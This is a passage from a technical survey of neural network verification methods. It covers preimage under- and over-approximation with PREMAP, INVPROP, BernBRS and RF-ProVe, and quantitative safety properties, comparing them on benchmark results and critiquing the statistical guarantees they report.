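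The table compares the two versions on three benchmarks from VNN-COMP: the stability of neural controllers, ACAS Xu, and networks that replace parts of computer systems. The times are totals for the problems proved.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With relaxed clipping | With complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability | 142.3 million | 92.4 million (99 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
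| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 3.1 million (151 s) | 1.5 million (169 s) |
| Computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.7 million (1,194 s) | 2.1 million (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping always left fewer subproblems, but on two of the benchmarks the extra work per subproblem outweighed the savings. It did better on the hardest problems. On a stability problem for a two-dimensional quadrotor with a large set of starting states, it finished in 29 hours, while α,β-CROWN without clipping and the relaxed version both hit the three-day limit without finishing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists Clip-and-Verify as that year's addition to α,β-CROWN.

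Other work has applied output constraints to different systems. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) encloses the states that lead to a target by minimising and maximising each coordinate in turn, with the next state restricted to the target. Albool and Shoukry enclose preimages for networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLUs. One network they tested was trained to imitate part of TinyBERT, a small language model. The guarantee covers the imitating network, and they checked only by experiment that this network agrees with the original.

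For computing preimages, tighter bounds may matter less than deciding where to split. Zhang and colleagues compared INVPROP with their own method, PREMAP, which uses less costly bounds but chooses its splits more carefully. On a parking problem with two inputs, INVPROP was slightly tighter and faster, with a coverage ratio of 1.06 in 0.84 seconds against 1.08 in 1.15 seconds. On three larger controllers the order reversed:

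| Controller | INVPROP: polytopes | Coverage ratio | Time (s) | PREMAP: polytopes | Coverage ratio | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 196 | 1.12 | 225 | 8 | 1.24 | 6 |
| Lunar lander | 221 | 1.38 | 358 | 90 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation | 205 | 1.88 | 361 | 13 | 1.23 | 9 |

PREMAP stopped once it reached its target ratio of 1.25, so the cart-and-pole times don't compare equally tight enclosures. On the other two controllers, PREMAP's enclosures were tighter and it ran at least seven times faster. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining PREMAP's choice of splits with INVPROP's tighter hidden-layer ranges.

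## Finding inputs certain to reach a given output set

An analyst needs an under-approximation of the preimage to prove that inputs reach an output set, because an over-approximation may also contain inputs that miss that set.

PREMAP, Zhang and colleagues' method, computes both under- and over-approximations of the preimage from the linear bounds that forward verifiers use. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) presented an earlier version that focused on under-approximations.

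### From a lower bound to a polytope

Suppose g is a linear function and g(x) ≤ f(x) for every x in the domain D. Then every input in D with g(x) ≥ 1.5 also has f(x) ≥ 1.5. The condition g(x) ≥ 1.5 is a linear inequality, so together with the sides of D it defines a polytope of inputs that certainly reach the output set. If several inequalities define the output set, PREMAP computes a linear lower bound for the function in each one and intersects the resulting half-spaces.

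In the example network, ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, so

y ≥ α1(x1 + x2) + α2(x1 − x2).

The choice of slopes determines how much of the preimage the polytope covers. For an under-approximation, the coverage ratio is at most 1, and higher is better.

| Slopes (α1, α2) | Lower bound on y | Inputs certain to give y ≥ 1.5 | Area | Share of the preimage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2x1 | x1 ≥ 0.75 | 0.5 | 89% |
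| (1, 0.75) | 1.75x1 + 0.25x2 | 7x1 + x2 ≥ 6 | 0.286 | 51% |
| (1, 0) | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 | 0.125 | 22% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | x1 | none | 0 | 0% |
| (0, 0) | 0 | none | 0 | 0% |

A forward verifier such as α-CROWN would choose the last row. It picks the slopes that maximize the bound's smallest value, and slopes (0, 0) prove y ≥ 0, the true minimum. This bound is useless for finding unsafe inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose slopes by the volume of the polytope they produce, and (1, 1) is the best single choice in the example by that measure.

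Several choices of slopes together can cover more of the preimage than one. The three polytopes for (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover all of it, because y is the largest of 0, 2x1, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. But they overlap, so adding their areas would count some inputs more than once. PREMAP instead divides the domain and chooses separate slopes for each part. Its polytopes do not overlap, so their volumes add up to the volume of their union.

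### How PREMAP divides the domain

The algorithm starts with one polytope for the whole domain and then repeats four steps:

1. it picks the subregion where the current polytope misses the most of the preimage;
2. it cuts that subregion in two, on an input or on a neuron;
3. it computes linear bounds for each part and adjusts their slopes and multipliers to enlarge the polytope;
4. it replaces the old polytope with the two new ones.

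The algorithm stops when the union reaches a target coverage or when it hits its iteration limit. An analyst can also stop it at any time and keep a valid under-approximation. Zhang and colleagues prove that a cut never makes the union smaller, if we ignore the randomness in the optimisation.

Computing the volume of a polytope exactly is slow in many dimensions, so step 1 uses random points. With N points drawn uniformly from a subregion C, its priority is

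vol(C)/N × (points whose output lies in the output set − points inside the polytope).

The user chooses in advance whether step 2 cuts on an input or a neuron. If it cuts on a neuron, PREMAP picks the unstable neuron whose on and off cases divide the sampled points most evenly.

Suppose the algorithm first cuts the example on the first neuron. Where that neuron is off, the output is h2, and the bound y ≥ x1 − x2 covers all the unsafe inputs on that side, an area of 0.0625. Where it is on, the best bound is still y ≥ 2x1, which covers an area of 0.46875. Together, the two polytopes cover 94 percent of the preimage, up from 89 percent. The first side now has priority 0, so the algorithm next cuts the second side on the other neuron. This gives the exact preimage as three polytopes.

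In a deeper network, a neuron's input is not a linear function of x, so the condition "this neuron is on" does not describe a polytope. PREMAP instead uses linear lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input. It counts an input x on the "on" side only if the lower bound is at least 0, and on the "off" side only if the upper bound is at most 0. The under-approximation omits inputs that meet neither condition, but can include them again once further cuts have fixed the neurons in earlier layers, because the neuron's input is then exactly linear in x.

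An input cut halves the range of one input. PREMAP tries every input, bounds both halves each time and keeps the cut with the best result. Scoring cuts by the volume covered often gives no guidance at first. In the example, halving the square along either input leaves the coverage at 89 percent. Repeated halving along x2 eventually gives the exact preimage, with cuts at 0, ±0.5 and ±0.75, but the coverage does not rise until the first cut at 0.75 or −0.75, because the slopes (1, 0) or (0, 1) cover more than (1, 1) only beyond those lines.

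Zhang and colleagues met a worse form of this problem, in which the first polytopes were empty whichever input they cut. They therefore replaced the count of covered points with a smooth score,

Σ σ(min over i of gi(xj)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

summed over the sampled points xj. Each gi is the lower bound for one output inequality, written so that the inequality holds when gi ≥ 0. A point that narrowly fails now counts for more than one that fails by a wide margin. On three learned controllers, the smooth score reduced the number of polytopes by an average of 44 percent and the running time by 51 percent.

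Step 3 uses the same score, but with a smooth approximation of the minimum so that PREMAP can use gradient ascent. In the example, slopes (0.5, 0.5) give an empty polytope, which stays empty under small changes to the slopes, so a plain count would have no gradient. The smooth score increases with both slopes, so the search moves to (1, 1).

Step 3 also adjusts a non-negative multiplier for each neuron that PREMAP has cut, as forward verifiers do when they split neurons. This helps in a deep network because the relaxation of the earlier layers may otherwise allow values of the neuron's input z that contradict the cut. The multiplier changes nothing in the example, since z is linear in the inputs and the polytope already includes the condition on the sign of z.

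### What the random points can affect

The random points influence where PREMAP cuts and which slopes it chooses, but every slope between 0 and 1 and every non-negative multiplier gives a valid lower bound. An unlucky sample can therefore lead to a small polytope or an unnecessary cut, but it cannot make PREMAP include an input that misses the output set.

The reported coverage is less certain because PREMAP estimates it from samples. PREMAP also uses this estimate to decide when to stop. With 10,000 random points in the example's square, about 1,400 would fall in the preimage, and the estimated coverage of the strip x1 ≥ 0.75 would typically be off by about 0.01. PREMAP therefore proves that every input in a union reaches the output set, but a claim that the union covers 90 percent of the preimage is only a statistical estimate. Other methods also give up certainty that every input reaches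 the output set. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* describes polytopes whose guarantee holds only with probability at least 1 − δ, for a chosen δ.

### Over-approximations from the same algorithm

To enclose the preimage, PREMAP uses upper bounds on the output instead of lower bounds, and shrinks the polytopes' volume instead of enlarging it. Each polytope then encloses the part of the preimage in its subregion.

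In the example, the first upper bound gives the same enclosure as INVPROP's first pass, x1 ≥ −0.5, with area 3. Cutting on the first neuron reduces the area to 1.5, and then cutting both sides on the second neuron gives the exact preimage. The under-approximation and the enclosure need separate runs because each run chooses cuts and slopes to suit only one of them.

### Exact and approximate preimages compared

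Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with the exact method of Matoba and Fleuret, in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. In the parking task, a network with 20 hidden neurons assigns each position in a square to one of four parking lots. The networks of the aircraft advisory system VCAS have 21 each. PREMAP's targets were ratios of 0.90 for under-approximations and 1.10 for over-approximations. The results are averages over the four lots and the nine VCAS networks:

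| Task | Method | Polytopes | Time (s) | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Exact | 13 | 3,175 | 1 |
| Parking | PREMAP, under-approximation | 4 | 1.1 | 0.945 |
| Parking | PREMAP, over-approximation | 4 | 1.1 | 1.081 |
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 6,363 | 1 |
| VCAS | PREMAP, under-approximation | 15 | 10.8 | 0.908 |
| VCAS | PREMAP, over-approximation | 1 | 1.0 | 1.041 |

When computing under-approximations, PREMAP was about 2,800 times faster than the exact method on parking and 590 times faster on VCAS, but it missed 5 to 10 percent of the preimage.

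Most of this advantage probably comes from the particular exact method used for comparison. Matoba and Fleuret's method works backward through all 2ⁿ on-off patterns of a layer with n neurons, so each extra neuron doubles the number of patterns. The VCAS network has one more neuron than the parking network, and the exact method took twice as long on it, or about 3 milliseconds per pattern in both tasks. The time barely depended on the number of polytopes in the preimage. Across the four parking lots, that number ranged from 7 to 20, but the times ranged only from 3,111 to 3,207 seconds.

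Few of these patterns can occur. Twenty lines divide a plane into at most 211 parts, so the parking network has at most 211 linear regions, compared with about a million patterns. With one of its four inputs fixed, a VCAS network has at most 1,562 regions. An exact method that visits only existing regions, such as Reachable Polyhedral Marching, should analyze networks this small in far less than an hour. The case for approximation is stronger for larger networks, which have too many regions to list.

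PREMAP reached its targets on all nine VCAS networks. The number of polytopes and the running time depended on the advisory as well as the network. Enclosing the preimage of a different advisory took up to 191 polytopes and 108 seconds.

### Larger regions and more inputs

The controllers in the next experiment were too large for the exact method. The controllers for balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft each have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The third controller, which steers an aircraft back into formation, has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Zhang and colleagues widened the range of one input in stages and aimed for ratios of 0.75 and 1.25. PREMAP reached both targets every time.

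| Controller | Width of the varied input | Under-approximation: polytopes | Time (s) | Over-approximation: polytopes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 1 | 25 | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| | 1.5 | 42 | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| | 2 | 66 | 31 | 22 | 11 |
| Lunar lander | 1 | 18 | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | 67 | 48 | 23 | 19 |
| | 4 | 97 | 76 | 90 | 72 |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation | 0.2 | 211 | 183 | 20 | 19 |
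| | 0.4 | 409 | 324 | 23 | 25 |
| | 0.6 | 677 | 590 | 43 | 42 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the growth for under-approximations as roughly linear in the size of the region, but they varied the width of only one input's range. The lunar lander has eight inputs, and doubling the range of each would multiply the volume by 256, so linear growth in volume would soon become unmanageable.

Under-approximations used more polytopes than over-approximations throughout. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the sides of each subregion, which an over-approximation can use as part of its boundary. An under-approximation usually has to stop short of them, so it needs finer cuts to reach similar precision.

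INVPROP can also produce under-approximations by enclosing the inputs that violate each output condition and keeping the rest. On the lunar lander, it needed 256 pieces and 325 seconds to reach a coverage of 0.76. PREMAP reached the same coverage with 12 polytopes in 8 seconds.

With few inputs, cutting on inputs usually works better than cutting on neurons, because one input cut can fix many neurons at once. On a small region for the cart and pole, input cuts needed 3 polytopes and neuron cuts needed 106. For the lunar lander, input cuts needed 36 polytopes instead of 134, but took 35 seconds instead of 14 because PREMAP tries every input before each cut. Trying every input is impractical for images, since a digit image has 784 pixels and testing a cut on each can use up a GPU's memory.

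Zhang and colleagues therefore cut on neurons for a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 100 neurons. The task was to find changed versions of an image that the network certainly still classifies correctly, when every pixel could change by up to a set amount. The multipliers made a large difference here:

| Largest change per pixel | Without multipliers: polytopes | Coverage ratio | With multipliers: polytopes | Coverage ratio |
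|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.07 | 247 | 0.75 | 40 | 0.76 |
| 0.08 | 522 | 0.75 | 290 | 0.75 |
| 0.09 | 733 | 0.17 | 563 | 0.75 |

Increasing the perturbation radius from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the input region by about 10⁵², yet PREMAP with multipliers needed only 20 times as many polytopes. The number of polytopes depends on how many neurons become unstable, which volume does not measure.

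Larger changes to fewer pixels were harder. When the pixels in a small patch could take any value, PREMAP needed only one polytope to cover everything for a 3 by 3 patch at the centre of the image. For a 4 by 4 patch there, it covered only 43 percent with 678 polytopes. For a 7 by 7 patch in the corner, it covered 86 percent with 7 polytopes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels affect the output more and so leave more neurons unstable. For over-approximations, the best multipliers were almost always close to 0 and brought little improvement.

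A later version, PREMAP2, is at least ten times faster on control tasks and also handles convolutional networks, according to *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025).

### Inner and outer sets in one run

BernBRS, the method that Albool and Shoukry published in November 2026, computes both approximations together for networks with Bernstein polynomial activations. On an interval [l, u], such an activation of degree n is

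σ(z) = c0B0(z) + … + cnBn(z), where Bi(z) = (n choose i)(z − l)ⁱ(u − z)ⁿ⁻ⁱ/(u − l)ⁿ,

and training sets the coefficients c0, …, cn. The functions Bi are never negative and always add up to 1. The activation's value is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest. On a smaller interval, a short calculation gives new coefficients, and they usually give a tighter range.

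For example, the coefficients of z² on [−1, 1] are 1, −1 and 1, which give the loose range [−1, 1]. On [0, 1] they are 0, 0 and 1, which give the exact range [0, 1].

BernBRS encloses each activation between two parallel lines with the same slope as the line through the curve's endpoints. The activation's Bernstein coefficients determine the vertical distance between the lines. For z² on [0, 1], they give z − 0.5 ≤ z² ≤ z, a distance of 0.5. On [0, 0.5], the distance is 0.125, so halving the interval divides the distance by four.

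Because the two lines for each neuron are parallel, the lower and upper bounds on the whole network are also parallel and differ by a constant. This gap is a sum with one term for each neuron. If the output set is {y : Hy ≤ h}, the inputs whose upper bound on Hy is at most h form the inner set, and those whose lower bound on Hy is at most h form the outer set.

The same approach on the ReLU example gives x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2, and each neuron contributes 1 to the gap of 2. For y ≥ 1.5, the outer set is x1 ≥ −0.5. The inner set is x1 ≥ 1.5, which is empty within the input region. PREMAP finds the strip x1 ≥ 0.75 without any cut because it can choose its lower slopes freely. Using one pair of parallel bounds avoids a second run but can require more cuts before the inner set is nonempty.

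BernBRS uses the gap to choose the cuts. Halving a neuron's interval should remove about three quarters of that neuron's term. Halving an input's range slightly narrows the intervals of many neurons, so the method adds up the expected reductions. It then makes the cut with the larger expected reduction, so the user does not have to choose between splitting inputs and neurons. Between cuts, it carries the output condition back through the layers to discard inputs that cannot reach the output set.

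Halving a neuron's interval achieves little when the neuron has many inputs, because the interval allows for every input taking its most extreme value at once, while almost all input points produce values near the middle. For a typical first-layer neuron with 1,024 inputs, the central 9 percent of the interval contains all but about 0.006 percent of the input volume. BernBRS therefore separates this central part from the two tails. Splitting p neurons independently would give 3ᵖ combinations, so BernBRS splits each later neuron only where all the earlier ones are in their central parts, which gives at most 2p + 1 pieces.

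Albool and Shoukry first ran BernBRS 859 times on random networks with two inputs. A check on 20,000 sampled points per run found no mistake in either set. They then tested image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. They chose each output set so that it contained the outputs of about half the input box. An over-approximation ratio of 2 therefore means that the method has excluded nothing. The table shows averages over three images for networks with four hidden layers, when each pixel can change by 8/255:

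| Images | Neurons per layer | First training method: under | Over | Second training method: under | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 0.63 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| | 500 | 0.48 | 1.60 | 0.14 | 1.82 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 0.43 | 1.49 | 0.16 | 1.74 |
| | 500 | 0.37 | 1.56 | 0.06 | 1.86 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| | 500 | 0.48 | 1.47 | 0.02 | 1.97 |

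The first training method limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. The second trains the network to have tight interval bounds. The wide networks from the second method were nearly intractable, so BernBRS's success depends heavily on how the network was trained.

The baseline, linear bounds with input splitting, did much worse in similar time. Its inner set was empty in all 108 runs, and its outer set was the whole box in 105. But input splitting is a weak baseline for problems with hundreds or thousands of inputs. Albool and Shoukry did not compare BernBRS with PREMAP, whose published version handles only ReLU networks, so it is unclear which method scales better.

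### Guarantees for a surrogate network

Few existing systems use Bernstein activations. To apply BernBRS to a system that doesn't, Albool and Shoukry build a surrogate, a network that stands in for the system, and compute the surrogate's preimage.

A proven bound on the difference between a surrogate s and the original f lets us convert results about s into results about f. Suppose s(x) and f(x) never differ by more than 0.1 on the domain. Then every input with s(x) ≥ 1.6 has f(x) ≥ 1.5, so an under-approximation of the inputs with s(x) ≥ 1.6 is also an under-approximation of those with f(x) ≥ 1.5. Agreement on a sample of inputs does not prove such a bound, because s and f may differ more elsewhere. In both of their case studies, Albool and Shoukry tested the connection to the original by experiment but did not prove it.

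The first concerns HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. The controller is a Bernstein network, so the surrogate replaces only the physics. Albool and Shoukry ran the robot 50 times and analysed five of its eight falls. They approximated the simulator with linear equations around each recorded path and combined these with the controller into one network. This network has up to 40 layers and covers 20 steps, or one second. BernBRS then found nearby starting states from which the network certainly predicts a fall, and others from which it certainly does not.

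The linear equations ignore changes in how the feet touch the ground, and they become less accurate farther from the recorded path. For some sampled starting states, they produced values as high as a million, which the simulated robot could hardly reach. Albool and Shoukry replayed states from the certified-fall sets in the original simulator, but they do not say in the text how many led to a fall.

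The second case study uses the language model TinyBERT, trained to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. Albool and Shoukry replaced its last block and classifier with a Bernstein network trained to imitate them. The modified model gave the same label as the original on 99.2 percent of 872 test sentences. Albool and Shoukry then took 43 sentences that both models labelled correctly and let one word vary in each, allowing each of the 312 numbers that represent the word to change by up to one standard deviation.

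Of the replacement words considered, 6,321 fell within these limits, counting a word once for each sentence it fitted. BernBRS proved that the surrogate keeps the correct label for 6,320 of them, and TinyBERT itself kept the label for all 6,321. In one positive review, for example, "ruthless" could replace "brutal" without changing the label.

This is good evidence about those particular words, but they are only isolated points in a 312-dimensional region. The proof also covers only the case where the numbers for the other words stay fixed. In a real sentence, changing one word alters those numbers too, because the first three blocks mix information between words, so the proof does not strictly cover even the surrogate's label for the rewritten sentence.

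## Measuring what share of inputs is unsafe

A yes-or-no verifier returns "unsafe" both for a network that fails on half of its inputs and for one that fails on a single input in a billion. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, point out that such answers cannot be used to rank networks by safety. For example, 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks violate property 2, which concerns a distant and much slower intruder. An engineer who wants the safest of the 34 needs to know how often each one fails.

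### Proving a share with preimages

Zhang and colleagues write such a requirement as a quantitative property (I, O, p), where I is a set of inputs, O is a set of outputs and p is a number between 0 and 1. The property holds if

vol({x ∈ I : f(x) ∈ O}) / vol(I) ≥ p,

which means that at least a share p of I, measured by volume, maps into O. Setting p = 1 does not quite give the ordinary safety property. If the unsafe set in the example were y ≥ 2, the unsafe inputs would be the edge x1 = 1, which has area 0. The safe share would be 100 percent, yet the network would not be safe.

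An under-approximation of the preimage proves a quantitative property if its volume is at least p × vol(I), because the true preimage is at least as large. An over-approximation of the same preimage cannot prove the property, because the true preimage may be smaller. But an over-approximation of the unsafe preimage gives an upper bound on the unsafe share, and so a lower bound on the safe share.

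In the example, the square has area 4. The strip x1 ≥ 0.75 is entirely unsafe and has area 0.5, so at least 12.5 percent of inputs are unsafe. INVPROP's repeated tightening shows that all unsafe inputs lie in x1 ≥ 1/3, so at most 33.3 percent are unsafe. The true share is 14.1 percent. These limits prove that at least 66 percent of inputs are safe and rule out 90 percent, but they are too loose to determine whether 75 percent are safe. Splitting the square at x2 = 0 lowers the upper limit to 20 percent, which proves that at least 80 percent are safe.

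### What a random sample can and cannot show

An alternative is to estimate the unsafe share by running the network on N random inputs and counting the failures. If the true share is s, the standard error of the estimate is √(s(1 − s)/N). With 1,000 inputs, this is about 1.1 percentage points in the example, so roughly 95 percent of samples would give an estimate between 11.9 and 16.3 percent. This range is much narrower than the one between the proved limits. The standard error does not depend on the network's input dimension, whereas preimage methods tend to need many more polytopes as that dimension grows.

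Sampling works less well when violations are rare, as on the earlier input set [−1, 0.55] × [−1, 1], where only 0.08 percent of inputs are unsafe. After 1,000 tests without a failure, an analyst can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the unsafe share is below 0.3 percent. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true share would take about 124,000 tests here, and about 100 billion if one input in a billion were unsafe. A sample also does not show where the remaining unsafe inputs are.

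### Why exact counting is harder than finding one violation

Marzari and colleagues define the violation rate as the fraction of allowed inputs that are unsafe. They restrict the inputs to a grid, which can be as fine as the computer's numerical precision, so that there are finitely many to count. They prove that computing this rate is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem.

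The 3SAT network described earlier shows why counting is this hard. Its output reaches k/2 only at inputs that encode a solution of the formula, so it has exactly one unsafe input per solution. Counting its unsafe inputs therefore also counts the formula's solutions, which is a standard #P-complete problem. Marzari and colleagues use the same kind of one-to-one correspondence in their proof.

NP-completeness makes it unlikely that any fast method can find even one violation. The counting result implies that even a fast yes-or-no verifier would probably not make exact counting fast. Seinosuke Toda proved that a fast exact counter could be used to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy quickly. This hierarchy is a series of classes that starts with P and NP and is believed to extend far beyond them. Approximate counting is easier, because a randomised algorithm with access to an NP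 solver can estimate such counts to within a small percentage, as Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983.

The unsafe inputs of the 3SAT network are isolated points with no volume, so this argument does not show that volumes are hard to compute. But Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the exact volume of even one polytope from its inequalities is #P-hard. The difficulty comes from the number of dimensions, and exact volumes are practical to compute when there are only a few.

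Marzari and colleagues' exact algorithm uses a verifier to check whether a box contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the algorithm halves the box and repeats the checks on each half. In the example, cuts at x1 = 0, 0.5 and 0.75 isolate the strip, but the two triangles have sloping edges, so the halving continues down to the grid's resolution. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the algorithm took more than three hours. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

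CountingProVe, an approximate method, samples unsafe inputs and cuts the box at their median, so that each half contains about the same number. It keeps one half at random and repeats this until the exact algorithm can finish the remaining box in a fraction of a second. Doubling the count once for each cut gives an estimate whose average is the true rate. The method then multiplies this estimate by 2^−β. By Markov's inequality, the result of a single run exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^−β. With β = 0.02 and 350 runs, the smallest estimate is too high with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 percent. Applying the method to safe inputs gives an upper limit on the violation rate.

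On one ACAS Xu network, this method put the share of inputs that violate property 2 between 2.35 and 5.22 percent after four hours. Ordinary sampling would have done better, since running the network on 10,000 random inputs takes seconds at most and gives a 99 percent confidence interval about one percentage point wide.

### PREMAP's procedure for quantitative properties

To check (I, O, p), PREMAP builds up an under-approximation of the preimage and compares its volume with p × vol(I) after each cut. It returns "true" once the volume is large enough. It returns "false" if the volume is still too small after it has split every unstable neuron, because the under-approximation is then the exact preimage. It returns "unknown" if it reaches its iteration limit first. When I is a polytope but not a box, PREMAP encloses it in a box and adds the inequalities of I to every polytope.

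Suppose we want to check whether at least 14 percent of the example's square gives y ≥ 1.5 (p = 0.14). The strip covers 12.5 percent. The first neuron cut raises the covered share to 13.3 percent and the second to 14.06 percent, so the procedure returns "true". For p = 0.15, it returns "false" after the same two cuts.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound whether it splits inputs or neurons. They prove completeness only for neuron splits, because input splits may never produce the exact preimage. Completeness also requires an iteration limit high enough for PREMAP to split every unstable neuron.

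The soundness proof assumes exact volumes, but the published algorithm estimates them. In the example, an estimate from 10,000 uniform points has a standard error of 0.35 percentage points. Even with the exact preimage, the algorithm would wrongly return "false" for p = 0.14 more than 40 percent of the time and wrongly return "true" for p = 0.142 about 35 percent of the time. It also checks the estimate after every cut and stops the first time it is high enough, which favours overestimates. Exact volumes would remove the problem, and using a statistical lower limit instead of the estimate would reduce it.

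The experiments asked whether three controllers choose the right action for at least 90 percent of inputs in a given situation:

| Controller | Situation and right action | Time (s) | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Own aircraft climbing, intruder descending: "clear of conflict" | 5.6 | 90.8% |
| Cart and pole | Cart right of centre, pole tilting right but swinging left: push left | 12.1 | 90.0% |
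| Lunar lander | Fast descent: fire the main engine | 429.5 | 90.0% |

With 10,000 samples, an estimate near 90 percent has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The VCAS result is well above the threshold by that measure, but whether the other two are above it depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues also ran PREMAP on a digit classifier for which α,β-CROWN had returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. Within about three seconds, PREMAP found two polytopes of correctly classified images that covered the whole input region, up to sampling error. This shows that any failures are rare, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is robust, because sampling can't distinguish full coverage from 99.99 percent.

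### PREMAP2: more samples, confidence intervals and weights

PREMAP draws all its random points at the start, and each cut divides them between two parts. If it starts with 10,000 points, a part made by ten successive even cuts contains about ten. PREMAP2, by Björklund and colleagues, draws more points when a part has too few. It starts from a point inside the part's polytope, picks a random direction, moves to a random position along that line within the polytope, and repeats. After enough steps, the points are spread uniformly over the polytope.

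PREMAP2 also reports confidence intervals for its volumes. It uses the bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times with replacement and measures how much the result varies. With 2,000 sample points per part, the 90 percent intervals were less than one percentage point wide on most tasks. However, a bootstrap interval is misleading when the sample contains no violations, because every redrawn sample also contains none and the interval for the unsafe share is exactly zero. An ordinary binomial calculation for 2,000 points would give an upper limit of 0.15 percent.

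Volume treats all inputs as equally likely, which is rarely true in practice. PREMAP2 therefore lets the user give each input x a weight w(x), and replaces plain averages over the sample with weighted ones. If the weight in the example is 1 − x1, so that inputs become rarer towards the right-hand edge, the unsafe share falls from 14.1 to 2.1 percent. The polytopes stay the same and only their measured size changes. Uneven weights make the estimate less reliable, because a few points then dominate it. The effective sample size,

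(Σ w(xj))² / Σ w(xj)²,

gives the number of equally weighted points that would be about as informative. In the example it is 75 percent of the actual number.

Björklund and colleagues used weights to compare how often networks predict a high income for men and for women. One network had only two hidden neurons, so PREMAP2 split both and obtained the exact preimage. Its estimate of the women's share, 58.4 percent, still varied by 2.6 points between runs because the effective sample size was only a few percent of the sample. ProbSpec, a tool by Boetius, Leue and Sutter, put the same share between 56.4 and 57.4 percent. It divides the inputs into boxes whose probabilities can be calculated without sampling.

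On a larger network, PREMAP2 put the share at 51.1 to 53.2 percent for women and 66.9 to 68.5 percent for men. These averages put the gap between 13.7 and 17.4 points, so they do not show whether it exceeds the allowed 15 points, although Björklund and colleagues conclude that it always does for this network.

The weights require a known distribution. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes a forward method for distributions that are only partly known. The method passes sets of values and bounds on their probability through the network to obtain guaranteed bounds on the probability that a linear safety property holds. The paper leaves an implementation to future work.

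PREMAP2 also handles convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image and have many more neurons to split. It chooses neurons by how loose their linear bounds are, and uses each cut to tighten the bounds of earlier layers as well as later ones. Björklund and colleagues tested it on traffic signs in which the pixels of a small rectangular patch, between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6, could take any value. The table shows how often each tool came within 10 percent of the true preimage's volume in ten minutes:

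| Tool | Fully connected network: under | Over | Convolutional network: under | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 50% | 86% | 36% | 89% |
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 94% | 70% | 94% |
| ProbSpec | 29% | 85% | 13% | 89% |

The over-approximations look easy because most random patches leave the label unchanged, so the whole input region often already encloses the safe inputs closely enough. A high safe share offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose a harmful patch even if such patches are rare. The share is more informative about accidental damage, if the weights assigned to patches reflect the damage that actually occurs.

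The tenfold speedup on control tasks needs a similar qualification, because Björklund and colleagues made both versions cut on neurons. With neuron cuts, PREMAP covered 27 percent of the cart-and-pole preimage in ten minutes, while PREMAP2 covered 78 percent in 21 seconds. But the original PREMAP had covered 75 percent in 31 seconds with input cuts. On the aircraft formation task, PREMAP2 covered only 47 percent in ten minutes, whereas PREMAP with input cuts had covered 75 percent in about three minutes. The experiments used different hardware, but for networks with few inputs, whether the method cuts on inputs or neurons appears to matter more than the version.

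### RF-ProVe: boxes that are probably almost pure

RF-ProVe, introduced in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, does not compute bounds on the network at all. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict which inputs reach the output set. Each tree divides the input space into boxes by asking whether single inputs exceed certain thresholds. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every training point reaches the output set, then tests each one on

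n = ln δ / ln R

new random points, and discards the box if any of them fails. If less than a share R of a box reaches the output set, the probability that all n points pass is below Rⁿ = δ. The experiments used R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which gives 1,379 points per box.

An accepted box can still contain inputs whose outputs fall outside the output set. In the example, the box x1 ≥ 0.7495 is slightly too wide, so 0.15 percent of it is harmless. It would pass the test about 13 percent of the time. The guarantee permits this because it allows up to 0.5 percent of wrong inputs, but the box is not an under-approximation.

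The guarantee also applies to each box separately, so if the forest proposed 1,000 boxes that were all slightly too impure, about one might pass. Dividing δ by the number of boxes would correct for this while only doubling the number of test points. A box that already contains n training points skips the new test, even though those points helped determine its sides and so are not an independent check.

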